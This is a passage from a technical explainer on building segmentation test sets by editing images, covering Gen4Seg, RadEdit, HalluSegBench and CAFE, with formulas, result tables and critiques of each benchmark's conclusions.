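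Gen4Seg generates two images in parallel from the recovered noise, a reconstruction of the photograph using the original caption and an edited version using the new one. The network's self-attention layers compare every part of the image with every other part, so their maps reflect which parts belong together. Gen4Seg copies these maps from the reconstruction into the edited run for half of the 50 steps, and other intermediate features for 80% of them. This technique, called attention injection, keeps the shapes in place while the new caption changes their surfaces.

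It does not keep the change within the object. Cross-attention layers link each word of the caption to places in the image, but only roughly, so the new blue of a train can tint the platform beside it. Gen4Seg therefore uses the object's mask M to correct the cross-attention maps. Let A_n(p) be the attention between word n and place p. The share of attention at p that belongs to the edited words is

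s(p) = (sum of A_j(p) over the edited words j) / (sum of A_n(p) over all words n),

and the mask-guidance energy function is

L = (1 − average of s(p) over all places p in M)².

L is zero when the edited words receive all the attention inside the mask. The program computes how L would change with each value of the edited image z\*, and adjusts the image in the direction that lowers L:

z\* ← z\* − η∇L.

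The step size η is 1, and the network's weights stay fixed. At each noise level, the program repeats the adjustment until L is at most 0.2. An average share of 30% gives L = 0.7² = 0.49, so the program keeps adjusting until the share is slightly above 55%.

As written, this formula rewards attention inside the mask but has no term for attention outside it. The researchers' own pictures of the attention maps show some remaining activity in the background. At every step, Gen4Seg therefore also overwrites everything outside the mask with the reconstruction:

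z\* ← M × z\* + (1 − M) × z,

where M is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside. This blend works on the compressed image, in which one cell stands for a block of 8 by 8 pixels. The protected area therefore has a coarser outline than the label, and the final expansion into pixels redraws the background as well. What surrounds the edited object is a close reconstruction of the photograph, not a copy.

The last safeguard is a ControlNet that receives the full segmentation map, so that the new picture follows the labelled outlines.

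The researchers tested these safeguards separately and together. They measured structural change with DINO distance, which compares the features that a vision network called DINO extracts from the original and edited images. The distance was 0.052 without safeguards, 0.048 with ControlNet alone, 0.036 with the energy function alone, 0.010 with the blend alone and 0.005 with all three. The blend preserves structure best, while the other two mainly help the edit succeed. With the blend alone, 63% of the edited images matched the new caption better than the old one, as measured by the image-text model CLIP. Adding the energy function raised the share to 70%, and adding ControlNet as well raised it to 74%.

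An earlier version of the pipeline, described in *Benchmarking Segmentation Models with Mask-Preserved Attribute Editing* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2024), confined the edit to the object by adding minus infinity to attention scores outside its mask, which reduces their weight to zero. This prevents the word "blue" from affecting the platform, but it does not direct more attention to the right parts of the train, as the energy function does. The energy function reduced the DINO distance for material edits from 0.007 to 0.004.

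Weather and style edits change the whole picture, so the energy function does not apply to them. These edits rely on attention injection and ControlNet to keep the labels correct.

Some photographs are still unsuitable for editing. Yin and colleagues show edits that break up the structure of overlapping objects and others that change the face of a person or animal. For appearance edits, Gen4Seg uses photographs with little occlusion whose largest object fills more than 20% of the image, with people and animals facing the camera manually excluded. These choices make the labels more reliable but exclude scenes like the half-hidden sports car.

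### Moving and shrinking objects

Changing an object's size or position makes its old mask wrong, but in a predictable way. Gen4Seg moves each pixel p of the object to

p′ = E × p + B,

where the matrix E contains a horizontal and a vertical scaling factor and B is a shift. Scaling also moves the object towards the corner from which the program counts pixels. If an object's centre is at (200, 200) and both factors are 0.6, the centre moves to (120, 120), and a shift of (80, 80) brings it back. The program applies the same transformation to the mask, so the new label is as accurate as the old one.

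Moving the object leaves a gap where it used to be. Gen4Seg uses LLaVA to suggest what should fill the gap, and an inpainting model paints it using LLaVA's answer and the new segmentation map. Gen4Seg also slightly enlarges and softens the border of the gap to hide the seam. An earlier tool, ImageNet-E, first erases the object completely and paints the whole area behind it. Gen4Seg repaints less of the picture because it pastes the moved object in directly, and its images resemble the original photographs more closely by one statistical measure.

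This is still a refined form of cutting and pasting, so a moved car can leave its shadow behind, and a bus that shrinks without moving further away can look like a toy. Only the object is scored, so errors in the newly painted background do not count directly, but they can still affect how the model handles the object.

### Thirteen models on Pascal-EA and COCO-EA

The researchers used Gen4Seg to build two test sets from the validation images of Pascal VOC, which has 20 object classes, and COCO-Stuff, which labels 80 kinds of object and 91 kinds of background, such as grass. They filtered the edited images automatically and by hand. Pascal-EA has 805 images with appearance edits and 848 with geometry edits, and COCO-EA has 2,879 with appearance edits and 3,034 with geometry edits.

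They tested 13 semantic segmentation models. Four are convolutional networks, which build their output from small neighbourhoods of pixels, and four are transformers, which use attention to relate distant parts of the image. The other five are open-vocabulary models. The table shows the mean IoU after appearance edits, in percent, averaged over all 13 models. The reconstructed images serve as the baseline.

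| Test set | Original | Reconstructed | Colour | Material | Weather | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal-EA | 84.4 | 83.2 | 80.5 | 60.0 | 79.6 | 76.2 |
| COCO-EA | 44.6 | 43.9 | 41.9 | 39.2 | 37.5 | 35.6 |

*Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* concludes that all models are more vulnerable to changes of material than to any other appearance edit. That is true only on Pascal-EA, where material edits lower scores by 23 points. On COCO-EA, style edits hurt more than material edits for all 13 models, and weather edits hurt more for 11 of them.

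Differences in how the two datasets are labelled probably explain much of this. Pascal VOC labels only objects, and the edited object is the largest in the picture, so a material edit affects most of what counts towards the score. COCO-Stuff also labels grass, sky and walls, which a snowstorm or a painted style changes but a material edit does not. A comparison between editing one object and editing the whole picture therefore depends on how much of the picture is labelled.

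The researchers interpret the 23-point loss as a sign that the models rely on surface texture. This is plausible and agrees with earlier work on classifiers, but some of the loss may come from labels that no longer fit the edited images. The instructions to the language model give "a wooden cat sculpture" as an example of changing a cat's material, and another example turns an airplane into "a wooden airplane model". A model that does not label a wooden sculpture "cat" may be right, but this counts as an error because the original label is kept. When Yin and colleagues looked at individual classes for two models in the earlier version, the loss was larger for cats, dogs and horses than for buses and trains. Incorrect labels would fit this pattern, although the generator's trouble with faces may also have contributed.

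The drop in score also depends on which values an edit uses. Yin and colleagues report that in the 2024 benchmark, turning photographs into paintings lowered scores by 7 points on average, while turning them into sketches lowered them by 57, so an average for "style" depends on how many of the images are sketches. Colour edits lowered scores by 8 to 12 points there, compared with fewer than 3 in Pascal-EA, probably because the researchers had deliberately chosen unusual colours such as violet and pink. The strength of the edit matters too. When they tripled the setting that controls it, the score of one transformer, Mask2Former, on wooden objects fell from 61% to 52%.

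To compare models, the researchers use a robustness ratio:

mR = (average mean IoU over the edited subsets) / (mean IoU on the baseline images).

The convolutional network PSPNet scores 72.0, 45.1, 70.0 and 63.8% on the four appearance edits in Pascal-EA, an average of 62.7%. Dividing this by the baseline of 76.1% gives an mR of 0.82, where 1 means no loss. The baseline is the score on the reconstructed images for appearance edits and on the original photographs for geometry edits.

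| Model | Type | Appearance, Pascal-EA | Appearance, COCO-EA | Geometry, Pascal-EA | Geometry, COCO-EA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet | convolutional | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| DeepLabV3 (V3+ for geometry) | convolutional | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| GCNet | convolutional | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| OCRNet | convolutional | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Segmenter | transformer | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
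| SegFormer | transformer | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| MaskFormer | transformer | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Mask2Former | transformer | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| OVSeg | open-vocabulary | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| ODISE | open-vocabulary | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| X-Decoder | open-vocabulary | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| CATSeg | open-vocabulary | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
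| SEEM | open-vocabulary | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

As a group, open-vocabulary models lose the least performance from appearance edits. The researchers attribute this to stronger networks and much more training data. But the advantage is small, and Segmenter, an ordinary transformer, does as well as some of them. On Pascal-EA, material edits cause nearly two thirds of the loss from the four edits, so the ranking there mostly reflects how each model handles wooden, stone or metal objects.

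The advantage disappears for geometry edits. DeepLabV3+, a convolutional network from 2018, has the highest ratio on COCO-EA, but that does not make it the better model. After the larger of two shifts in position, SEEM falls from 27.4% to 24.9% and DeepLabV3+ falls from 22.1% to 20.8%, so SEEM still scores higher despite losing more.

In the 2024 version, Yin and colleagues concluded instead that transformers were not necessarily more robust than convolutional networks. Mask2Former lost 24 points on average and DeepLabV3+ lost 18. The switch from points to ratios does not explain the change, because the 2024 figures correspond to ratios of 0.73 and 0.76, which still favour DeepLabV3+. In 2026, Mask2Former has a ratio of 0.89 on Pascal-EA and DeepLabV3 has 0.84. The two benchmarks use different editing methods and attribute values, which seems to be enough to reverse the order of the models,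 so the rankings are less trustworthy than the large effects.

### Size, position and combined edits

Moderate geometry edits lower mean IoU only slightly on Pascal-EA. The average mean IoU is 72.8% on the original photographs, 71.3% and 69.7% for two degrees of shrinking, and 70.9% and 69.5% for two distances of movement. Stronger shrinking lowers scores much more. At strengths of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, DeepLabV3+ scores 62%, 30% and 10%, and OVSeg scores 78%, 40% and 21%.

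Small objects are harder to segment, and an error of a few pixels lowers their IoU more. But shrinking an object further also leaves a larger gap to repaint, so the edit itself does more damage. Without a reconstruction control for geometry edits, these results don't show how much of the effect comes from object size and how much from repainting. A suitable control would cut out each object, repaint a border of similar size around it and put it back unchanged.

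Combined edits are directly relevant to finding systematic errors. Average mean IoU on the test images was about 80% when only the colour was changed, about 70% when only the size was changed, and about 60% when both were changed. Each edit by itself lowers the score by roughly three points, so the combination seems to lower it by more than the two separate drops added together. Some of the extra loss may come from editing each image twice.

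### Does data augmentation help?

Data augmentation means altering training images so that a model learns from more varied examples. Gen4Seg trained Mask2Former with four common augmentation methods and tested it on Pascal-EA. CutOut blanks out squares, and CutMix replaces a rectangle with a piece of another image and its labels. AugMix combines several distortions, such as rotation and colour changes. The fourth method, from Hendrycks and Dietterich, adds blur, fog and noise.

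All four augmentation methods lowered the ratio for appearance edits, from 0.89 to between 0.82 and 0.84. Part of the drop occurs because the ratio divides by the score on the reconstructed images, which augmentation raised from 87.5% to between 89.6% and 91.6%. In absolute terms, AugMix raised the weather score from 85.3% to 87.0% and the style score from 79.1% to 80.8%. But all four methods lowered the absolute score on material edits, from 61.5% to between 48.5% and 56.8%.

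The 2024 version found something different here too. CutMix raised Mask2Former's score on wooden objects from 61.1% to 64.8% and on stone ones from 62.9% to 66.7%, and barely changed it on metal and paper. The tables give one figure for each method and don't show how much it would vary if the researchers trained the model again, so neither result is a good enough basis for choosing an augmentation method.

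Only CutMix helped with geometry edits, raising the ratio from 0.94 to 0.98. The researchers attribute the gain to CutMix exposing the model to displaced and partly visible objects. It also exposes the model to pasted patches with visible edges. Since Gen4Seg moves objects by pasting them, CutMix may have taught the model to ignore traces of the edit.

The edited images can also serve as training data. The researchers trained another transformer, SegFormer, on city photographs together with versions that Gen4Seg had edited to show rain, fog, snow and night. Its average score on real photographs in these conditions rose from 47.0% to 51.0%, but its score on ordinary city photographs fell from 67.9% to 63.5%. The edits evidently resemble real conditions closely enough to be useful for training.

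### RadEdit: one mask to edit and another to keep

Even a generator that follows outlines can change the wrong feature if two features usually occur together in its training data. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, in which air leaks between the lung and the chest wall, by inserting a tube called a chest drain, so most X-rays with a drain also show a pneumothorax. Pérez-García and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 487,680 chest X-rays, and it learned this correlation. When they used the model to remove the pneumothorax from an X-ray without using masks, the drain disappeared too.

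The most useful test images are X-rays with a drain but no pneumothorax, because they can show whether a model has learned to recognise the disease or only the drain used to treat it. Such images are rare, making up 1% of CANDID-PTX, a collection of labelled chest X-rays.

RadEdit solves the problem with two masks. The edit mask marks the region to change, here the pneumothorax, and the keep mask marks the region to preserve, here the drain. The area outside both masks can change to fit the edit, which avoids the visible seams that appear when everything outside a single mask stays frozen.

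The method first encodes the X-ray with DDPM inversion. Unlike DDIM inversion, DDPM inversion adds fresh random noise to the original separately for each noise level and stores the results. For each stored version, it then calculates the correction the diffusion model needs to arrive exactly at the next cleaner one. These corrections hold much of the X-ray's structure, and the method reuses them during the edit.

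At each step of the edit, the program strengthens the caption's influence in the usual way, by amplifying the difference between the noise estimates with and without it, but only inside the edit mask:

ε = ε_without + w × (ε_with − ε_without),

with w set to 15. Outside the edit mask, it uses only ε_without, so the words have no direct effect there. Finally, it overwrites the keep mask with the stored version of the original at the same noise level. If the network has started to remove the drain, this step restores it. The correlation remains in the generator but can no longer affect the drain.

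Pérez-García and colleagues used this method to make 628 X-rays that showed a drain but no pneumothorax, whereas the real test set had 16. A classifier trained on CANDID-PTX was right on 93.3% of the ordinary test images but only 17.9% of the edited ones. Another model, trained to outline the pneumothorax as well as detect it, was right on 93.7% of the ordinary images and 81.7% of the edited ones. Its accuracy on the edited images suggests that most of the edits had removed the pneumothorax and that the first classifier had been relying on the drain.

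To test segmentation, they added abnormalities to X-rays of mostly healthy patients and kept the original lung masks as labels. The edit mask covered one or both lungs, and when it covered only one, the keep mask covered the other. They compared a model trained on MIMIC-Seg, a small set of mostly healthy patients, with one trained on CheXmask, a larger set with many abnormalities. The table gives their Dice scores in percent.

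| Test images | Trained on MIMIC-Seg | Trained on CheXmask |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 97.4 | 95.5 |
| Oedema added | 93.8 | 93.9 |
| Pacemaker added | 85.0 | 87.3 |
| Consolidation added | 85.9 | 88.1 |

Consolidation is a region where fluid or other material fills the air spaces and looks white on an X-ray. The model trained on MIMIC-Seg often excluded such regions from the lung, and it traced around pacemakers as if they marked the lung's edge. It performed better than the other model on the unedited images, so an ordinary test would have favoured it.

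The model trained on CheXmask also lost 8.2 points with pacemakers and 7.4 with consolidation. Either these images are hard even for a model trained on many abnormalities, or some edits moved the edge of the lung and made the label wrong. Only the difference between the two models, about four points in each case, is good evidence that training on healthy patients caused a weakness.

The oedema test shows that the masks alone do not prevent leakage. When DDIM inversion replaced DDPM inversion and the masks stayed the same, the CheXmask model's score fell from 93.9% to 86.2%. RadEdit also assumes that the features it must separate mostly occupy different parts of the image. But an X-ray flattens the chest into one plane, so a drain may run across the pneumothorax. Where the two masks overlap, the keep mask takes precedence because the program applies it last, so some of the disease may remain.

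The method does not cover conditions that change the shape of an organ. For example, an enlarged heart covers more of the lungs, so the old lung masks would be wrong. Pérez-García and colleagues suggest enlarging the heart's mask by a chosen amount and adjusting the lung masks to match, but they did not try this. Gen4Seg does something similar when it shrinks an object and transforms its mask.

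## Edits that test whether a text-prompted model should answer at all

Most of the edits described so far leave the labelled object in the picture, so the target model should return a mask for it. But users of a text-prompted model can also name an object that is not there, and the model should then return no mask. It may instead return a confident, neatly drawn mask of something else. This also happens on unedited images. *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) gives an example in which SAM 3, prompted with a full list of classes for aerial images, marked tennis courts as basketball courts.

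Ordinary mask-overlap scores do not show this error, because most test sets only ask for objects that are present. Adding requests for absent objects does not solve the problem by itself. The true mask is then empty, so TP and FN are both zero, and

IoU = 0 / (0 + FP + 0) = 0

for any mask the model returns. A single stray pixel scores the same as a mask that covers an entire bus. If the model correctly returns nothing, the formula gives 0 / 0, which has no value.

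Testers can check whether a model declines to answer without editing the image, by asking for an object that isn't there. But models can often reject these requests easily because they are implausible, like a request for a giraffe in a kitchen. In *Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning*, Li, Juvekar and colleagues (2025) instead replace an object in the image with a similar one and then ask the model for the original.

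### HalluSegBench: replacing the object

The first version of Li and colleagues' benchmark, HalluSegBench, had 1,340 pairs of images covering 281 object classes. The current version has 3,673 pairs covering 816 classes, with 1,739 pairs for testing and the rest for training. About three quarters of the pairs come with a direct description of the object, such as "red cup on the left". The other descriptions require some reasoning, such as "item used for watering plants".

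To make a pair, the researchers start with a labelled photograph, for example one of a blue bus. A vision-language model writes an instruction to change the bus into another common object of similar size and shape, such as a yellow taxi. The new object must not appear elsewhere in the picture or fit the original description. GPT-4o's image generator then makes the edit.

The bus already has a mask from the original dataset. For the taxi, the researchers use Grounded SAM, which finds an object from a text prompt and outlines it. They check all the edited images by hand and discard those with visible flaws or wrong masks. This check matters because Grounded SAM is itself text-prompted and can make the kind of error the benchmark tests for.

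Each pair provides four tests:

| Image | Request: "blue bus" | Request: "yellow taxi" |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with the bus | Mask of the bus | No mask |
| Edited, with the taxi | No mask | Mask of the taxi |

Each image and each request appears twice, once where the right answer is a mask and once where the right answer is no mask. A model therefore cannot do well by always answering, never answering, or refusing whenever it detects signs of editing.

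The two images are meant to be identical outside the replaced object. According to the supplement to *Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning*, the generator receives a mask and a written instruction to leave everything else unchanged. Neither guarantees that it will, so edit leakage is possible here too.

### Scoring a mask that should not exist

Li and colleagues use two kinds of score. The first compares a model's masks for right and wrong requests. Let IoU_fact be the overlap between the model's "blue bus" mask and the real bus in the original photograph. IoU_textual is the overlap between its "yellow taxi" mask and that same bus. IoU_visual is the overlap between its "blue bus" mask and the taxi in the edited image. Then

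ΔIoU_textual = IoU_fact − IoU_textual

ΔIoU_visual = IoU_fact − IoU_visual.

Higher values of ΔIoU_textual and ΔIoU_visual are better. Suppose a model segments the bus with an IoU of 0.80. When prompted for a yellow taxi in the same photograph, it marks part of the bus, with an IoU of 0.30. When prompted for a blue bus in the edited image, it marks most of the taxi, with an IoU of 0.60. Its ΔIoU_textual is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 and its ΔIoU_visual is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, so editing the image causes more false segmentation than changing the prompt.

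These differences also depend on how well the model segments objects that are present. If a model gets an IoU of 0.40 on the bus and correctly returns no mask for both wrong requests, it scores only 0.40 on each measure. A model that never returns a mask scores 0, as does one that always returns the same mask. The supplement treats values near zero as signs of hallucination, but some may occur because the model missed an object that was present.

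The second score, the Confusion Mask Score (CMS), looks only at the wrong requests. Let M be the true mask of the object that is actually there. The model's mask consists of a part C that covers this object and a part N that lies elsewhere. Then

CMS = (α|C| + |N|) / (α|M|),

where the bars mean the number of pixels and α is set to 3, so a pixel on the similar object counts three times as much as one elsewhere. If the taxi covers 1,000 pixels and the "blue bus" mask covers 600 of them plus 300 pixels of road, the CMS is (3 × 600 + 300) / (3 × 1,000) = 0.70. An empty mask scores 0, the best possible value. A mask that covers exactly the taxi scores 1, and larger masks can score more.

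A model that never predicts anything gets a perfect CMS, so CMS is informative only alongside ΔIoU or another measure of how well the model finds objects that are present.

### Results by model

The table shows the results for direct descriptions. All the models combine a language model with a segmentation network. Seg-Zero and VisionReasoner also write out their reasoning before choosing an object. SESAME's developers trained it on requests for absent objects. RobustSeg is Li and colleagues' own model.

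| Model | CMS, original image (lower is better) | CMS, edited image (lower is better) | ΔIoU_textual (higher is better) | ΔIoU_visual (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-7B | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| LISA-13B | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| PixelLM-7B | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| PixelLM-13B | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| GLaMM-7B | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Seg-Zero | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
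| VisionReasoner | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| SESAME-7B | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| RobustSeg | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

Larger models are not clearly better at returning nothing. The 13-billion-parameter version of LISA has a higher ΔIoU_visual than the 7-billion version, but almost the same CMS on the original images. Written reasoning does not prevent the error, since VisionReasoner has the worst CMS on the original images. The error is worst on small objects. In the edited images, LISA-7B has a CMS of 0.99 on small objects and 0.60 on large ones.

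Li and colleagues conclude that changing the image misleads models more than changing the words does. The CMS results support this conclusion, with worse scores on the edited images for eight of the nine models when the prompt is a direct description and for all nine when it requires reasoning. The ΔIoU results are less consistent, with six of the nine models doing worse on the visual measure for each type of prompt.

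Vague descriptions could explain part of the difference. The researchers warn the vision-language model in its instructions that some original descriptions are vague or meaningless, such as "yep". If the original description of the bus was "the one on the left", it would also fit the taxi, and a mask of the taxi would be a reasonable answer. The rules exclude such replacements, and the manual check probably removed some that got through, but the published results do not show how many remain.

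### Training a model to return nothing

To make RobustSeg, Li and colleagues trained a model on all four combinations of image and request. The training loss, which measures the errors that training tries to reduce, is

L = L_pos + λ × L_neg.

L_pos covers the two combinations in which the object is present, and compares the model's mask and text with the correct ones. L_neg covers the two in which the object is absent, so the correct mask is empty and the correct text says that no such object exists. The weight λ is 1. Training took less than six hours on eight GPUs.

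Li and colleagues report that RobustSeg reduces hallucinations by 30%, which matches the average of four reductions in CMS relative to SESAME. RobustSeg improved much more on the easier task of rejecting a wrong name for an unedited object. On these original images, CMS fell by 46% for direct descriptions and 49% for requests that require reasoning. On the edited images, it fell by only 6% and 18%.

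Even the 6% is doubtful. In the supplement's breakdown by object size, SESAME has a better (lower) CMS than RobustSeg on the edited images for medium objects (0.41 against 0.46) and large ones (0.36 against 0.37). RobustSeg is ahead only for small objects, by about 0.01. No mixture of these sizes can produce its overall lead of nearly 0.03 in the main results, so at least one set of figures must be wrong or come from a different version of the model. The score is also sensitive to λ. RobustSeg's CMS on these images rises from 0.40 when λ is 1 to 0.51 when λ is 0.8 and 0.46 when λ is 1.2, both worse than SESAME's 0.43.

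Better evidence comes from FP-RefCOCO, which pairs real photographs with false descriptions. RobustSeg correctly judged whether the described object was present in 83.4% of cases, compared with 79.8% for SESAME and 51.4% for LISA-7B. It also segmented the objects slightly better than SESAME. However, both RobustSeg and SESAME had trained on this type of data.

Other researchers change only the training requests, which takes fewer resources than editing images. *Conversational Image Segmentation* (2026) used a vision-language model to write requests for plausible but absent objects, such as a wine glass on a dinner table without one, and requests with a wrong attribute, such as "the wooden chair" for a metal chair. In the published examples, the segmentation model returned false masks before this training and empty ones afterwards. SAM 3's developers also trained it on difficult false phrases,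 so its remaining errors are not simply due to a lack of such examples.

Training a model to refuse can make it refuse too often. The supplement warns that such systems may miss rare or safety-critical objects. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* tries to limit the harm from this training by having a separate component learn to decide whether the concept is present. That component's errors do not affect the training of the part that draws the mask, so learning to refuse does not make the masks worse.

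### CAFE: keeping the region and changing what it appears to be

HalluSegBench replaces the whole object, so each edited image needs a new mask. *From Pixels to Concepts*, by Liang, Wang and colleagues, keeps the original mask and changes the surface, surroundings or material instead. Its benchmark, CAFE (Counterfactual Attribute Factuality Evaluation), was published in May 2026 and has 2,146 samples, each with one valid and one misleading prompt.

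| Edit | Example | Valid prompt | Misleading prompt | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface ("superficial mimicry") | A suitcase with a giraffe pattern | "suitcase" | "giraffe" | 1,111 |
| Surroundings ("context conflict") | A teddy bear in a snowy landscape | "teddy bear" | "polar bear" | 593 |
| Material ("ontological conflict") | A cloud in the shape of an airplane | "cloud" | "real airplane" | 442 |

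The photographs and masks come from three existing datasets. Google's Gemini 3 wrote the edit instructions and the prompts, and Google's image model Nano Banana 2 made the edits. Reviewers kept 4.4% of the edits.

The instructions separate surface edits from material edits. A new surface must look like paint or a printed wrapping, so a suitcase with a giraffe pattern is still a suitcase. A material edit must change the whole object enough that its old name no longer applies. Gemini's instructions exclude a dining table made of ice, because people would still call it a dining table. A change of surroundings is supposed to leave the object's own pixels unchanged.

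### Scoring the teddy bear

CAFE scores each response on two points. The model accepts a prompt if its confidence reaches a threshold t, which is 0.5 for SAM 3. Its mask is "target-aligned" if its IoU with the labelled object is at least 0.3. For the teddy bear in the snow, the possible outcomes are:

| Prompt | Confidence | Mask on the teddy bear | Mask elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| "teddy bear" | At least 0.5 | True positive | False negative |
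| "teddy bear" | Below 0.5 | False negative | False negative |
| "polar bear" | At least 0.5 | Target-aligned false positive | Unaligned false positive |
| "polar bear" | Below 0.5 | True negative | True negative |

When prompted with "polar bear", SAM 3 marked the teddy bear with high confidence, a target-aligned false positive. If it had marked a snowdrift with the same confidence, the false positive would have been unaligned. A response with a confidence of 0.3 would have been correct regardless of the mask.

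The target-aligned false-positive rate is

AFPR = (number of target-aligned false positives) / N,

where N is the number of misleading prompts. SAM 3's AFPR is 20.5%, or about 440 of the 2,146 prompts. Unaligned false positives add another 0.7%, so SAM 3 accepts 21.2% of misleading prompts in total.

The IoU threshold of 0.3 is lenient, but raising it to 0.7 barely changes SAM 3's AFPR. Most of the false masks therefore fit the object closely, so the model is locating the object accurately but matching it to the wrong name.

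### What the models accept

The table shows the share of prompts that each system accepts, in percent.

| System | Misleading, surface | Misleading, surroundings | Misleading, material | Misleading, all | Valid, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 10.3 | 7.9 | 66.3 | 21.2 | 80 |
| YOLO-World | 18.7 | 70.5 | 89.6 | 47.6 | 89 |
| OpenSeeD | 1.1 | 4.7 | 63.3 | 14.9 | 49 |
| Grounded SAM 2 | 90.5 | 98.1 | 99.3 | 94.5 | 100 |
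| OWLv2 + SAM | 7.0 | 25.5 | 62.7 | 23.6 | 80 |
| SAM 3 + GPT-5.5 | 8.1 | 12.0 | 29.2 | 13.5 | 97 |

Liang and colleagues do not report the last column directly, but it follows from their false-positive rates and a second score, the image-level Matthews correlation coefficient (IL-MCC). This measures how well a model's decisions to accept or reject agree with the right answers. With equal numbers of valid and misleading prompts,

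IL-MCC = (v − m) / √((v + m)(2 − v − m)),

where v and m are the shares of valid and misleading prompts that the model accepts. SAM 3 has an m of 0.212 and an IL-MCC of 0.590, which gives a v of about 0.80.

OpenSeeD accepts fewer misleading prompts than SAM 3, but it also rejects about half of the valid ones, so much of this apparent advantage comes from failing to recognise objects. Grounded SAM 2 accepts nearly every prompt, yet its mask quality score on valid prompts alone is 60.3, not far below SAM 3's 65.4. A test limited to objects that are present would therefore miss its main weakness. Grounded SAM 2's results also depend on the confidence threshold, which Liang and colleagues set to 0.2 after tuning on another dataset. A higher threshold would reduce false positives but also reject some valid prompts.

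Material edits are the hardest for almost every system. By the same calculation, SAM 3 accepts 88% of valid prompts after surface edits and 94% after changes of surroundings, but only about 42% after material edits. It accepts the old name much more often than the new one. In 37.8% of the material samples, it fails to find the object under its valid name but marks it under the misleading one.

Liang and colleagues report scores only for the edited images, so the results do not show how many of these errors the edits cause. SAM 3 might also accept "polar bear" for a teddy bear on a sofa, in which case the snow would not be the cause. It can confuse similar things without any editing, as when it marked tennis courts as basketball courts. Running the misleading surface and context prompts on the original photographs would provide the missing comparison.

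### Adding a verification step

Liang and colleagues also tested a system in which GPT-5.5 uses SAM 3 as a tool. GPT-5.5 receives the image and the prompt, and must call SAM 3 for a mask at least once. It can then zoom in on the masks, try another phrase, accept a mask or report that the object is absent. It has up to ten turns.

In one example, the prompt is "ECG monitor" and the picture shows a desktop computer in a medical room. SAM 3 marks the computer. GPT-5.5 finds no heart trace on the screen, tries the prompt "patient monitor", gets no masks and correctly reports that the object is absent. In another example, the researchers covered a toy bird with tiger stripes. SAM 3 marks the bird as a "toy tiger", and GPT-5.5 zooms in on the stripes and accepts the mask.

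The verification step lowers the overall share of misleading prompts accepted from 21.2% to 13.5%, but raises it from 7.9% to 12.0% after changes of surroundings. Compared with SAM 3 alone, the system makes errors on about 24 fewer images after surface edits and about 24 more after changes of surroundings. These two changes cancel out, so all of the net improvement comes from the material edits, where errors fall from about 293 to 129.

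Liang and colleagues do not explain the increase. One likely reason is that GPT-5.5 makes the system more likely to answer in general. After changes to the surroundings, the share of valid prompts it accepts also rises, from about 94% to 99%. The instructions for GPT-5.5 encourage this by telling it to try more general phrases when SAM 3 finds nothing, and to mark a related object if the request is only "slightly inaccurate". It could replace "snowboarder" with "person", which would lead SAM 3 to mark the skateboarder in the snow. Nearly half of the additional false masks are not on the edited object, which also fits a broader search for something to mark.

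The large improvement on material edits may come partly from hints in GPT-5.5's instructions. They warn that an object's surface, surroundings or material may have changed, and state that a marble statue of a person is a sculpture, not a person, which is the rule CAFE uses to score these edits. A system in ordinary use would get no advance warning of which kind of trick to expect. Testing GPT-5.5 with neutral instructions would show how much of the improvement depends on the hints.

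### When the right answer is open to dispute

The material edits make up a fifth of the samples but nearly two thirds of the misleading prompts that SAM 3 accepts. Without them, its overall error rate would be 9.5% instead of 21.2%.

These samples also have the most debatable labels, for the same reason as Gen4Seg's wooden cats. Someone pointing at a cloud shaped like an airplane may well say "look, an airplane". Older datasets allow for this ambiguity. In LVIS, a large collection of labelled photographs, a toy deer can count as a toy, a deer and a toy deer. Carion and colleagues likewise accept more than one interpretation of a phrase when they score SAM 3.

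Liang and colleagues respond to this objection with more specific misleading prompts. They use "real airplane" instead of "airplane", "living human" for a person turned into a sculpture, and "functional blender" for a blender made of wax. Three people reviewed each remaining image, and it entered the benchmark only if at least two of them considered the edit reliable and the prompts correct.

This mostly settles what the words mean to people. A cloud that looks like an airplane is not a real airplane. The evidence of agreement could be stronger, because one reviewer could disagree with the majority of two, and Liang and colleagues do not report how often that happened. The reviewers also judged prompts that Gemini had already written. Asking them to name the object before they saw the prompts would have been a stricter test.

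SAM 3 may not take the word "real" into account. Most adjectives in its prompts, such as "striped" or "yellow", describe something visible, whereas "real" mainly excludes imitations. If SAM 3 largely ignores the word, it treats "real airplane" as "airplane", which makes marking the cloud much more understandable.

SAM 3 is sensitive to wording. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* found that, on photographs of glass objects, the model accepted the prompt "glass" for 93% of the images and "see-through object" for 1%. Its pixel-level output located the glass almost equally well with both prompts, with IoUs of 0.88 and 0.84. SAM 3 can therefore reject a prompt because the phrase is unusual rather than because of the image. The same may be true of some of the valid prompts for material edits, such as "amethyst crystal" for a dove turned into a sculpture.

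Two further tests would help separate the explanations. Testers could run "airplane" and "real airplane" on the same edited image. If SAM 3's confidence hardly changed, it would probably be ignoring the adjective. They could also run "cloud" on ordinary clouds. If SAM 3 segmented those but not the airplane-shaped cloud, the shape would be the likely cause. Either problem would give a wrong mask to a user who asked for real airplanes, but a developer would need different training data to fix each one.

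## Checking that the image and its label are right

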